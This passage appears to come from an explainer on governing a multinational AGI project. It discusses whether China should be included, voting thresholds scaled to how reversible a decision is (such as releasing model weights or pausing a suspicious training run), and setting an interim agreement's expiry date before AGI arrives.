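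Whether to include China is another difficult choice. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies, partly because its members would be less likely to accept authoritarian rule. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31%. But excluding China could intensify the race and would leave the second-largest holder of compute outside the rules. An agreement to limit development needs China from the beginning, whereas a group of countries can start setting conditions for their own markets without it.

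Voting rules can depend on how hard a decision is to reverse. Releasing a model's weights or changing its basic instructions is hard to undo and should need broad agreement. A pause in a suspicious training run is easier to reverse, so a few members should be able to order one. To stop them from using pauses as blackmail, each pause could expire after thirty days unless a larger share of members voted to renew it.

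An interim agreement is quicker to negotiate, but it favours whichever country is ahead when it expires. Designers could correct this by making the project's permission to train larger models expire on the same date as the agreement. The leading country would then need the others' consent to continue, provided they could still enforce the rule. The date should therefore come before AGI. Since nobody can be sure when AGI will arrive, it is safer to set the date too early, which would require some extra negotiation, than too late, which could leave the other members with no say.
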